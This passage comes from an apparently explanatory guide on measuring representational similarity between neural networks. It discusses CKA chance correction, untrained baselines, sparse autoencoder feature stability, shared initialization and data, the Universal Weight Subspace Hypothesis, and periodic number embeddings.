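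CKA is more likely to mislead, because its chance level rises with the number of units in a layer relative to the number of inputs, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. In a very wide layer of random values, every input's vector is nearly at right angles to every other's, so each input is similar only to itself. Any two such layers therefore have nearly the same table of dot products, even though they have nothing in common. For n inputs and layers of pure noise with d units each, CKA is roughly d ÷ (n + d). That is 0.5 with as many units as inputs, and about 0.89 with eight times as many, the widest case in Gröger and colleagues' data. Real layers usually have a lower chance level than this, because most of their activity varies along relatively few directions, but wide models still score higher by chance.

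Depth inflates scores as well. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models offer 2,304. With more pairs, the best score tends to be higher by chance. Since larger models are usually wider and deeper, raw scores can rise with model size even if the models are no more alike.

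Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

1. Compute the score the researcher intends to report, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs for one model, so that its representation of a dog might be paired with the other model's representation of a teapot. Use the same shuffle for all of its layers.
3. Compute the same score again, including the search for the best pair of layers.
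4. Repeat many times (200 in their simulations), and take as the threshold τ the level that only about 5% of scores exceed.
5. Report (score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

A raw CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if the threshold τ is 0.50, but 0.56 if τ is 0.10. The independence test for weights also used shuffling, but it shuffled hidden units to detect shared starting weights. Shuffling the inputs instead tests whether two models respond to them in related ways, whatever the cause.

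The team then repeated the comparison behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, with 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned pictures. Raw CKA again rose with model size, but the rise largely disappeared after the correction. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Better language models therefore matched vision models more closely in which items they place near each other. A version of CKA that concentrates on short distances showed no alignment after the correction, so the match did not extend to how close those items are.

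Gröger and colleagues call the surviving claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, whose *Categories* discusses relations between things. It is weaker than the original, since networks with the same overall arrangement must also have the same neighbours, but not the other way round. A correlation of 0.45 isn't zero, so "largely disappeared" is a fairer description than "disappeared". The correction assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if a dataset contains twelve pictures of each object, the shuffle has to account for those groups. Other researchers have already used the method in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), with 500 shuffles for each pair of models.

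### Untrained networks and noise

Shuffling removes likeness unrelated to the inputs, but leaves likeness that the inputs or the architecture can produce without learning. Researchers measure this unlearned likeness by comparing untrained networks.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) used a random-weight baseline for 14 of the 16 language models it studied. Usama and Chang gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 for pairs of trained models and 0.864 for pairs with the same architectures but random weights.

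Part of that gap could be an artefact. With 800 inputs and thousands of units per layer in most of these models, the chance level for CKA may be high, and it may be higher for random networks than for trained ones. But neighbour overlap, which barely has this problem, was also higher for untrained pairs (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), where chance is about 0.006.

Untrained networks probably agree with one another because their random layers roughly preserve the similarity between the raw texts. Two problems that share many words start out with similar representations, and these tend to stay similar as they pass through each network. Usama and Chang also point to features of the transformer design, such as the connections that carry each layer's input forward unchanged.

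They conclude that learning drives models apart from a common starting point. The averages support this, but similarity varied widely between layers. In the trained models, CKA was 0.944 in the middle layers, higher than the untrained figure. It was only 0.274 in the layers after the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. A comparison restricted to the middle layers might give the opposite result.

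A study of vision models seems to contradict the language results. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models using 22,248 pictures of objects. They broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. One dimension might have high values for animals, for example, and another for red things. They matched each model's dimensions one to one with every other model's, scored how well the matched dimensions agreed, and used shuffled pictures to correct for chance. The averages were:

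| What they scored | Compared with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Raw pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Trained models | Trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Untrained networks | 0.223 |

Even noise gets a score slightly above zero. About 5% of chance matches exceed the threshold, and the method sets the rest to zero, so nothing cancels them out.

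The first four rows suggest that training produces nearly all the likeness. The last row shows why Usama and Chang could find the reverse. They compared untrained networks with each other, and when Mahner and colleagues did the same, the untrained networks agreed about as well as the trained ones. The gap between 0.223 and 0.196 means little, since the two figures come from different sets of networks. Both results can hold because training replaces a likeness that comes from the raw inputs and the architecture with a different likeness, which may be larger or smaller.

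A claim about convergence requires that trained networks share something that untrained ones lack. Here they do, since a score of 0.047 means that the dimensions trained models share are almost absent from untrained ones. A study that reports only the trained score, or only one of the two untrained comparisons, can't establish this. Usama and Chang did not report how similar their untrained models were to their trained ones, so their figures show how similar the models within each group are, but not whether the two groups share the same similarities.

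Untrained networks are also a useful check on claims that shared features are natural. Mahner and colleagues found that the more widely a model's dimensions were shared, the better it predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.67 among untrained networks, so most of that relationship doesn't need learning. Untrained networks were much worse at the task itself, with 35% correct against 44% for trained networks, where guessing gives 33%. The difference in correlation was clearer for recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, at 0.74 for trained models and 0.06 for untrained ones.

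### The choice of test inputs

The choice of inputs can change the result even when the networks and the similarity measure stay the same. If the flowers are left out of the table of six pictures, the CKA between networks A and B rises from 0.26 to 0.85. Both networks then seem to do the same thing, separating animals from vehicles. They place the two groups in opposite order, but CKA ignores reflections. The flowers revealed the difference because A places them beyond the vehicles and B places them beyond the animals.

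In *Objective Drives the Consistency of Representational Similarity Across Datasets* (2025), Laure Ciernik and colleagues tested whether the pairs of vision models that were most alike on one set of pictures were also the most alike on others. This depended mainly on how the models had been trained. Models that learned from pictures without labels kept much the same pattern of likeness across datasets, while models trained to classify images or to match images with text were less consistent. The correlation between likeness in representations and likeness in behaviour also varied with the dataset.

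Mahner and colleagues found more stability, though in a coarser sense. They ranked models by how widely their dimensions were shared, and the ranking stayed similar when cluttered scenes replaced pictures of single objects, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

In language models, the difficulty of the inputs matters too. Usama and Chang found that their models were more alike on problems that few of them solved (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. A researcher would therefore conclude that models converge as they succeed if the tests covered only mathematics, and the opposite if they covered only science questions.

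Splitting the inputs into groups also raises the similarity expected by chance, because each group contains fewer inputs. With five inputs and thousands of units, unrelated noise would give a CKA close to 1, so the score of 0.912 on the five problems that all 14 models solved does not by itself show strong agreement. Usama and Chang attribute this result partly to the small sample.

### The choice of instrument

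Scores such as CKA compare whole layers. To compare particular features, researchers first have to find them, and the tool they use may not find the same ones twice. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activity h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction in the layer's activity, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. Training pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct h accurately while keeping most z values at zero for any one input. Researchers then treat each direction as a feature and try to work out which inputs activate it.

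Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, changing only the random seed that set the autoencoder's starting weights. They paired the features one to one to maximize total similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by its detecting weights and matching by its direction d both gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% were shared. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000, 42% were. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

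Some of the features that failed to recur still made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test rated that description as accurate. Making sense to a human reader is therefore poor evidence that another run would find the feature. It may not even show that the model learned anything, since Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on random, untrained transformers also yield features with plausible descriptions.

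These results set a ceiling for comparisons between networks. If two autoencoders trained on one network share 30% of their features, then a 30% overlap between two different networks is no sign that the networks differ. Mahner and colleagues calculated a similar ceiling for their own method. When they broke down the same model's similarities several times from different random starts, the typical agreement was 0.84. Their most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, which is 64% of that ceiling.

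The instrument can also create false agreement. Another team matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of autoencoders called Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every autoencoder in the collection started from the same random seed, and they think the matches probably depend on that. If so, some of the likeness was inherited from the autoencoders' shared seed rather than from the model.

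Paulo and Belrose found more overlap when the autoencoder had fewer features, trained for longer, or used an older design that penalises activity instead of allowing a fixed number of features at a time. Earlier studies that used the older design with fewer features on GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in common.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer an explanation for the missing features. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature recurred. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

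The unstable features, those that recurred in at most 5% of runs, spanned approximately the same part of the activity space in each run, but they pointed in different directions within it. Suppose three features describe a three-dimensional space. In one run, they might point along the three edges of a cube that meet at a corner. In another, one feature might point along the diagonal from that corner through the middle of the cube, with the other two at right angles to it. The diagonal's cosine similarity to each edge is 1/√3, or about 0.58, which is below the cut-off of 0.7, so it counts as a new feature even though both sets of features span the same space.

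The stable features also matter more to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstructed activity and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. Removing stable features worsened its predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. They also built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these reconstructed GPT-2's activity almost as well as ordinary autoencoders.

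To test whether two networks share a feature, it makes sense to train several autoencoders on each network with different seeds and start with the features that recur across seeds in each network. For the remaining features, it makes more sense to compare the spaces they span, because a search for one matching direction can fail even when both networks contain the same information.

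## Test the effect of shared starting weights

A score above the baseline shows that two networks have something in common, but not why. To find the cause, a researcher can change one thing the networks share, train again and see how much of the likeness survives. Starting weights are a good place to begin, because changing them takes only a new random seed. However, "the same initialization" can describe three different situations, and each needs its own control:

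| What the networks share | What it can explain | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A trained base model | Learned features, mistakes and the order of units | Compare models from separate pretraining runs |
| One random draw of starting weights | The order of units, and possibly which of several solutions training reaches | Train again with a new seed and keep everything else fixed |
| Only the initialization scheme | Whatever follows from the typical size of the starting weights | Change the scheme, and measure untrained networks |

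Subtracting the base model's weights from those of its descendants only partly removes the effect of their shared starting point. The 17th unit in a layer, for example, still has much the same function in every descendant, and the base still influences which weights fine-tuning changes.

The effect of shared starting weights can be measured by comparing two groups of networks with the same architecture and training data. Networks in the first group all start from the same randomly drawn weights, while each network in the second starts from a separate draw. If pairs in the first group have an average similarity of 0.8 and pairs in the second 0.7, the shared weights account for 0.1. The rest of the similarity above the baseline must have another cause.

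### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

A much-discussed claim from December 2025 is an example of mixing up these situations. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that networks of the same architecture converge on a few shared directions in their weights "regardless of initialization, task, or domain". They have since revised the paper and added experiments.

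Their method is a form of principal component analysis, which looks for the main directions in which a set of data varies:

1. Take the same layer from every model and stack the rows of its weight matrix into one tall table. Each row holds the weights leading into one unit.
2. Subtract the mean.
3. Find the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on.
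4. Keep the first few directions, rebuild a model's weights from them, and test whether the model still works.

If the models had nothing in common, the variance should be spread over many directions. Kaushik and colleagues found that, for their largest collections, 16 or fewer directions held most of it. They also used these directions to rebuild several vision transformers (image networks with the transformer design) that they had not used to find the directions. Average accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 87.8%.

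The paper's appendix lists the models, which makes it possible to check their pedigrees:

| Collection | Common trained base? |
|---|---|
| 500 Mistral-7B adapters | Yes, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 |
| About 300 Stable Diffusion XL adapters | Yes, Stable Diffusion XL |
| About 500 vision transformers | Yes, apart from a few whose names suggest another origin |
| About 50 LLaMA-3-8B models | Yes |
| 177 GPT-2 models | Mostly; a few may come from separate pretraining |
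| 8 Flan-T5 models | Yes |
| 9 ResNet-50 image classifiers | No |
| 20 StyleGAN2 image generators | Mostly no; a small number are fine-tunes |
| 20 generators of 3D shapes | No |

All the large collections therefore consist mainly of related models. One figure caption described the 500 vision transformers as "randomly initialized", but the appendix lists them as fine-tuned versions of a single model, vit-base-patch16-224. The GPT-2 collection is less varied than its size suggests, because about 120 of the roughly 200 listed models come from one account and, judging by their names, appear to be variants of one project.

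Critics objected that fine-tunes of one base model share a coordinate system. Their units are in the same order, so the same position in the table refers to roughly the same thing in every model. Separately trained transformers would have their units in different orders because of permutation symmetry, so stacking their weights would mix unrelated quantities. On this view, the large collections show only that fine-tuning leaves a model close to its parent, which was already accepted.

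### What subtracting the mean removes

In the revised paper, Kaushik and colleagues correctly point out that subtracting the average model from every model removes the common base. Their algorithm instead subtracts the average of all the rows in the table from each row, and they list this as a departure from their theory.

Shared starting weights can strongly affect a comparison. Suppose two models are fine-tuned from a base model in which unit 1 has incoming weights (9, 1) and unit 2 has (1, 9). Fine-tuning changes only the first weight of unit 1, raising it by 1 in model A and lowering it by 1 in model B.

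| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, original weights | (10, 1) | (8, 1) |
| Unit 2, original weights | (1, 9) | (1, 9) |
| Unit 1 after subtracting the average model | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Unit 2 after subtracting the average model | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Unit 1 after subtracting the average row, (5, 5) | (5, −4) | (3, −4) |
| Unit 2 after subtracting the average row, (5, 5) | (−4, 4) | (−4, 4) |

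Subtracting the average model leaves only what fine-tuning changed, but subtracting the average row leaves the difference between the base's two units. A single direction, close to (1, −1), then accounts for about 99% of the variance. An analyst would find a strong direction shared by the two models, but it would come almost entirely from the base. The same could happen in the collections of full models, where the base's weights are usually much larger than the changes from fine-tuning.

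The adapters avoid this problem because they store only the change that fine-tuning makes, as the product of two small matrices. The table therefore never contained the base model's weights. Five hundred unrelated changes to a large model should need hundreds of directions, so it is a real finding that a few capture so much of them. This helps explain why fine-tuning takes little compute and why merging fine-tuned models often works.

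Still, all 500 adapters modify the same model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and use its coordinates. Their shared directions therefore count as one case of how a model responds to training on different tasks, however many adapters there are. Another of the paper's tests suggests that, even for this one model, finding the shared directions takes many adapters. The team took directions from some of the adapters and used them to rebuild adapters for nine other tasks. The original adapters scored 73.7 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The rebuilt ones scored 55.8 when the directions came from 50 adapters, 71.9 with 250, and 72.3 with 450.

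Kaushik and colleagues also note that the same change can be split into two matrices in many ways. Their analysis therefore depends on which split the developers stored, and applying it to the product of the matrices would avoid this ambiguity. The adapters' own starting weights are another possible cause. Developers usually fill one of the two matrices with random numbers and the other with zeros. If they used the same random seed for all 500 adapters, the adapters shared their initial random numbers as well as a base model.

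### The networks trained from scratch

The strongest reply to the critics is the set of models that share no base. The nine ResNet-50 networks each started from random weights and learned from a different dataset, including everyday objects, scenes, faces, medical scans and house numbers. For five of them, the team took the shared directions from the other eight networks and used them to rebuild the ninth. The original five had an average accuracy of 81.00%. The result for the rebuilt networks depended on how much of the variance the directions captured:

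| Variance kept | Accuracy, target network excluded | Accuracy, target network included |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.69% | 62.71% |
| 70% | 69.97% | 71.56% |
| 80% | 77.91% | 78.26% |
| 90% | 80.41% | 80.45% |
| 95% | 80.85% | 80.85% |

At 80% and above, it makes almost no difference whether the target network helped define the directions. So whatever these directions are, they recur in networks with separate starting weights and mostly different data.

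However, the directions are very small. They describe kernels (the filters of a convolutional network), and a 3 × 3 kernel has only nine numbers. For ResNet-50, the team stacked individual kernels, so the "subspace" for a layer of 3 × 3 kernels has at most nine dimensions, whereas a row of a transformer's weights has hundreds or thousands. Just over half of ResNet-50's convolutional weights are in 1 × 1 kernels. The method can't compress these because each is a single number, so a rebuilt network keeps them all.

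Even so, the result for 3 × 3 kernels is far from what chance would produce. In an untrained network, the nine numbers in a kernel are independent draws with equal variance, so each direction holds a ninth of the total variance, and capturing 80% takes eight directions. ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million 3 × 3 kernels, and in a related experiment with three of the trained networks, the 80% setting used 2.10 million coefficients, or fewer than two directions per kernel on average. A shared initialization scheme alone would spread the variance evenly, so it doesn't explain this result.

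The experiment also avoids the problem of unit order, because it pools all the kernels in a layer and shuffling the units would leave the pool unchanged. Only the coefficients record which kernel connects which units, and these come from the network being rebuilt. The experiment is therefore good evidence that separately trained image networks build their filters from similar small patterns. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues reported something similar in 2012, when they found that the first layer of an image network learns filters for edges and colours. The experiment doesn't test whether the networks arrange those patterns into similar circuits.

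The StyleGAN2 test has the same limitation. Its 20 networks generate images of subjects such as faces, animals and maps, and the team rebuilt 3 × 3 kernels in nine of 13 layers. Across 18 networks, a standard score for image quality and variety barely changed, from 3.208 to 3.204. But matching images from the original and rebuilt networks were noticeably different, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of the full brightness range.

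The 3D generators come closest to testing the wider claim, because they are ordinary networks with full weight matrices. Each of the 20 networks started from random weights and learned a single shape. The team kept 95% of the variance in 18 of 22 layers and measured how far the generated points lay from the true shape. The average distance rose from 0.051 to 0.087, and its standard deviation rose from 0.007 to 0.080, so some shapes came out much worse than others. The result is hard to interpret because the appendix doesn't give the number of directions needed to reach 95%, and any collection of weights will keep that much variance with enough directions. "Randomly initialized" also doesn't specify whether the 20 networks used different seeds or the same one.

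None of the controls trained from scratch is a transformer, although most of the paper's models and its most striking numbers come from transformers. A suitable experiment would match the units of transformers trained from different random starting weights, stack their weights, and compare the result with a baseline from shuffled or untrained weights. The "full-seed" PolyPythias would do for a first attempt. Until someone tries this, the evidence supports the narrower claims that models fine-tuned from one base vary along few directions and that separately trained convolutional networks share small filter patterns.

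### What the theory assumes

The revised paper contains several theorems, but Kaushik and colleagues don't present them as a proof of universality. The main one assumes that the tasks are random draws from some population, and shows that the directions found in a sample of models approach those of the whole population as the sample grows. The part of the error due to having few models shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of models, so quadrupling the number of models roughly halves it. The theorem guarantees a good estimate of the main directions, but does not explain why there should be only a few, or why models with different starting weights should share them.

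The theorem is about the functions that networks compute, and a further result connects it to their weights. That result uses each model's displacement from a single reference set of weights, θ₀. In the paper's example of an exact connection, every model is a simplified network trained by gradient descent from θ₀. The theory therefore fits fine-tunes of a common base much better than networks trained from different starting weights.

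Another theorem does cover two networks trained independently on samples of the same kind of data. Under certain assumptions, the networks' main weight directions in each layer agree more closely as the amount of data grows. One assumption is that training selects the directions along which a layer's inputs vary most. The paper describes this as a substantial assumption that nobody has established for general networks.

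A second assumption is a bigger problem for networks with separate starts. The theorem assumes that if two networks have similar main directions in one layer, the inputs to their next layer have similar covariance matrices (tables of how strongly each pair of inputs varies together). Swapping two hidden units in one network breaks this assumption, because it also swaps two rows and two columns of the next layer's matrix. In effect, the theorem requires the two networks' units to be in matching order already, which the critics said separate starts would not provide.

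### When two runs commit to the same solution

A common base and a common random draw are two ends of a scale, since a researcher can also copy a network partway through training and let the copies continue separately. In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues used this idea to find out when a network's starting point settles where it will end up. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the same data in a different random order. Then they tested networks at points on the straight line between the two results:

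w(α) = (1 − α) · w₁ + α · w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two networks' trained weights, and α runs from 0 to 1. If error stays low along the whole line, the networks are in the same region of good solutions. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. If error rises in the middle, a barrier separates the networks.

Two networks can have a barrier between them even if they compute the same function. In the earlier example of permutation symmetry, unit 1 had an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 5, and unit 2 had −2 and 4. Suppose f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For x = 1, the network outputs 5 × 3 + 4 × 0 = 15, and so does its copy with the units swapped. Halfway between the two networks, both units have an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 4.5, so the output is 4.5 × 0.5 + 4.5 × 0.5 = 4.5.

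Frankle and colleagues found that copies of a small network for recognising handwritten digits ended up connected even when the copies were made before any training. Two copies of a larger image network with identical starting weights ended up on opposite sides of a barrier because they saw the data in different orders. If the copies separated later in training, the barrier disappeared. This change came within the first few per cent of training for networks on a small image dataset, and after roughly a fifth for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

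Gül Sena Altıntaş and colleagues reported in 2025 that a tiny change to the weights early in training is enough to make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues. The mislabelled PolyPythias, which ended up far from Pythia-160M despite sharing its starting weights, may be an example of this divergence.

For large networks, sharing random starting weights is a weak form of common ancestry. It can leave traces in the order of the units, but it doesn't determine which solution a network reaches. Sharing a trained base is a much stronger form, because fine-tuning begins long after earlier training has determined this. In 2020, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between image networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but did find one between networks trained from random weights.

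However, two networks that learned the same thing can still have a barrier between them, as the swapped units show. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most barriers between separately trained networks would vanish if one network's units were reordered to match the other's. The next year, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues did this for two wide ResNets trained separately on small images, and the barrier almost disappeared. It remained in narrower networks, so reordering isn't always enough. When reordering does remove the barrier, that is good evidence of convergence, because two runs with unrelated starting weights have reached the same solution apart from the arbitrary order of their units. The analysis of weight subspaces lacks this reordering step.

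### What changes when only the seed changes

Barriers are measured between finished networks, whereas *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracks how similar language models are throughout training. It uses PolyPythias of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the study can't separate their effects. The labelling error in the PolyPythias concerned a different series.

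The study compares the models' predictions for the next token by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) · log [p(s) / q(s)]

Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly. If one model gives "the" 80% and "a" 20%, and the other gives 60% and 40%, it is about 0.09. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over 4,662 tokens of English text and over pairs of seeds, and found four phases:

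| Training steps | What the models are doing | Likeness between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Giving every token about the same probability | Steady |
| 16 to 256 | Learning how common each token is | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Starting to use context | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | Refining their use of context | Rises slowly, depending on size |

The models' similarity in the first phase clearly comes from their shared initialization scheme, which makes the starting weights small enough that any draw gives nearly uniform predictions. The models therefore agree before they have learned anything. In the second phase, they agree because they are learning the same simple statistics, which leave little room for variation.

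The third phase is more surprising because every model keeps improving at prediction while the models grow less alike. Suppose there are only two contexts, and in each the next word is "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%. At first, both models give 50% to each word in both contexts, so they agree, and each has an average loss of 0.69. Then one model learns the first context and the other learns the second. Each model's average loss falls to 0.51, but they now disagree in both contexts. They will agree again only when both have learned both contexts. A researcher who compared two models at this stage could easily conclude that they would end up with different solutions.

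Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest barely reconverged and ended about as unlike one another as they had been at the start. Reconvergence began at about the time the models got better at using distant context, an improvement that other researchers link to induction heads (circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it). Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these circuits may stabilise training, but the only evidence is the timing. They also warn that changes in the learning rate during the early phases could have affected the pattern.

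Reconvergence was also uneven. Models agreed most on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They diverged more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for rare tokens they ended up less alike than before training. An average over all tokens can therefore hide a large remaining effect of the seed on some of them.

The same phases appeared when the models chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A set of BERT models, which fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, also diverged and then slowly reconverged. The saved versions of these BERT models skip the first 20,000 training steps, so any earlier phases would not show up.

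The reconvergence of the larger models gives some support to a claim of convergence. They had no shared starting weights to explain their final agreement, and that agreement goes beyond the uniform predictions that the scheme produces. But the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and agreement in predictions doesn't show that the models use the same features to compute them. The models also all learned from the same text, which could explain much of their agreement.

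## Test the effect of shared training data

Training runs that differ only in their random seed learn from the same documents. If a feature appears in all of them, each run may have formed it separately, but the shared text could be the reason they all did. The runs also share an architecture, a tokenizer and a training method.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) was an early search for features shared between language models. It compared five GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data but different seeds, to find out whether individual neurons (hidden units) in one model had counterparts in the other four. The researchers ran 100 million tokens of text through all five models. For each neuron in the first model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

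A search through tens of thousands of neurons will find some correlation by luck, so the researchers set a baseline by repeating the search after mixing the other models' neurons together with a random rotation. They counted a neuron as universal if its best correlations, averaged over the four other models, exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 did, or about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, and about 4.2% in the small GPT-2. Many of these neurons had functions that are easy to describe. Some responded to a single letter and to words beginning with it, and the researchers found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Others responded to medical text, or changed the chance that the next token would be a year.

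Gurnee and colleagues deliberately kept the data and architecture the same to make universality as likely as possible, so that their result would be a rough upper limit for models with less in common. That makes sense for their question, but "universal" here only means "found across seeds".

The small percentages also understate how alike the models are, because a network can represent a feature as a direction that combines many neurons. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared Pythia-160M models with different seeds. Rotating one model's layer onto another's aligned the two almost as well as the best linear map. Matching neurons one to one worked less well. Two layers can therefore hold much the same information even if few of their neurons correspond.

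### Changing how much data two networks share

The direct way to measure the effect of shared training data is to vary how much of it two networks share. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sets of examples whose overlap ranged from 0 (no shared examples) to 1 (identical sets). If each network learns from 10,000 pictures, an overlap of 0.5 means that 5,000 of them are the same. They used ten seeds for image models and six for text models, which makes it less likely that a chance result in one run would be mistaken for an effect of data.

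They also did the reverse, keeping the pictures fixed and changing the task. They used a dataset called ColorShapeDigit800K, whose pictures vary in colour, shape and digit, so one network can learn to name the colour and another the digit from the same images.

They used mutual information to measure how closely the similarity between networks followed each kind of overlap. Mutual information is the average of the pointwise mutual information that appeared in the mathematical argument for the Platonic representation hypothesis, and it is zero if knowing the overlap doesn't help predict how similar two networks are. The score was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 for the two together. These scores are not shares of a total, so 0.566 doesn't mean that task overlap explains 57% of the similarity.

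The scores also don't show that tasks matter more than data in general, because they depend on how far the experimenters varied each factor, and they varied the task much more drastically. Naming colours and naming digits require different parts of a picture, whereas two random samples from one dataset contain the same kinds of things in about the same proportions. Samples with an overlap of 0 have no examples in common but still come from the same source, like two halves of one web crawl. The 0.360 is therefore best read as the effect of sharing particular examples.

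Some settings went against the overall trend. Li and colleagues also compared only networks with matching architectures, so their results don't show how much data overlap matters when the architectures differ, as with a convolutional network and a transformer.

The ICML 2026 version, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, covers a wider range of models and is more cautious. It reports that overlap in data or task is associated with greater similarity in many settings, clearly for models that classify images or text and more weakly for models that generate language. The weaker result matters because most current claims about convergence concern models that generate language. One possible reason for it is that any large sample of text contains the same common words and constructions, so removing the shared documents changes little. The paper also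 reports that, in vision models, an image altered to fool one network is more likely to fool another that resembles it.

### Periodic patterns in number tokens

Overlap experiments show that training data matters, but they don't identify which property of the data produces which feature. Researchers have traced this link in detail in only a few cases, including how language models represent numbers.

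A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looked at the embeddings e(n) of the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is one token in the Llama 3 tokenizer. They used a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into repeating waves:

F(T) = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) · exp(−2πi·n/T)

Here N is 1,000. The squared length of F(T) is the power at period T, which measures how strongly the embeddings repeat every T numbers. A spike at period 10 means a number's embedding depends partly on its last digit, and a spike at period 2 means it depends partly on whether the number is odd or even.

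Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer language models such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a vector without training a language model. They then replaced each number's embedding with a count of how often the number occurs in a body of text. The counts had the same spikes, presumably because people favour round numbers, so that 40 and 50 are more common than 43 and 47.

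They next tested whether a simple linear classifier, or probe, could read a number's remainder from its embedding. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) ÷ (1 − 1/T)

Guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%. For a fair comparison, three networks were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text with the same tokenizer. One was a transformer, and the other two were recurrent networks, which read text in order and carry a running memory forward. The recurrent networks were an LSTM, a design from 1997, and the newer Gated DeltaNet.

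| System | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10? | κ at period 2 | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Raw counts, no network | Yes | Chance | Chance |

A κ of 85 at period 10 means that the probe predicts the last digit correctly about 87% of the time. The LSTM's failure seems odd at first because its embeddings have more power at period 10 than the transformer's.

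### Why a spike does not guarantee a readable remainder

Fu and colleagues explain the gap with a theorem. If the numbers are grouped by last digit and the embeddings in each group are averaged, the total power at period 10 and its harmonics (10/2, 10/3 and so on) equals N times the spread of those ten averages. When the power is zero, the averages are all the same, so a probe that relies on differences between them cannot tell the groups apart. But nonzero power doesn't guarantee that a probe will succeed, because it has to classify single numbers, and the ten groups can have different averages while overlapping almost completely.

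The second half of the theorem makes this precise. However large the power, there are embeddings with at least that much power for which no linear classifier does more than slightly better than guessing. The proof uses made-up embeddings that place each number at one point on a line:

position = A × (last digit) + B × (the number without its last digit)

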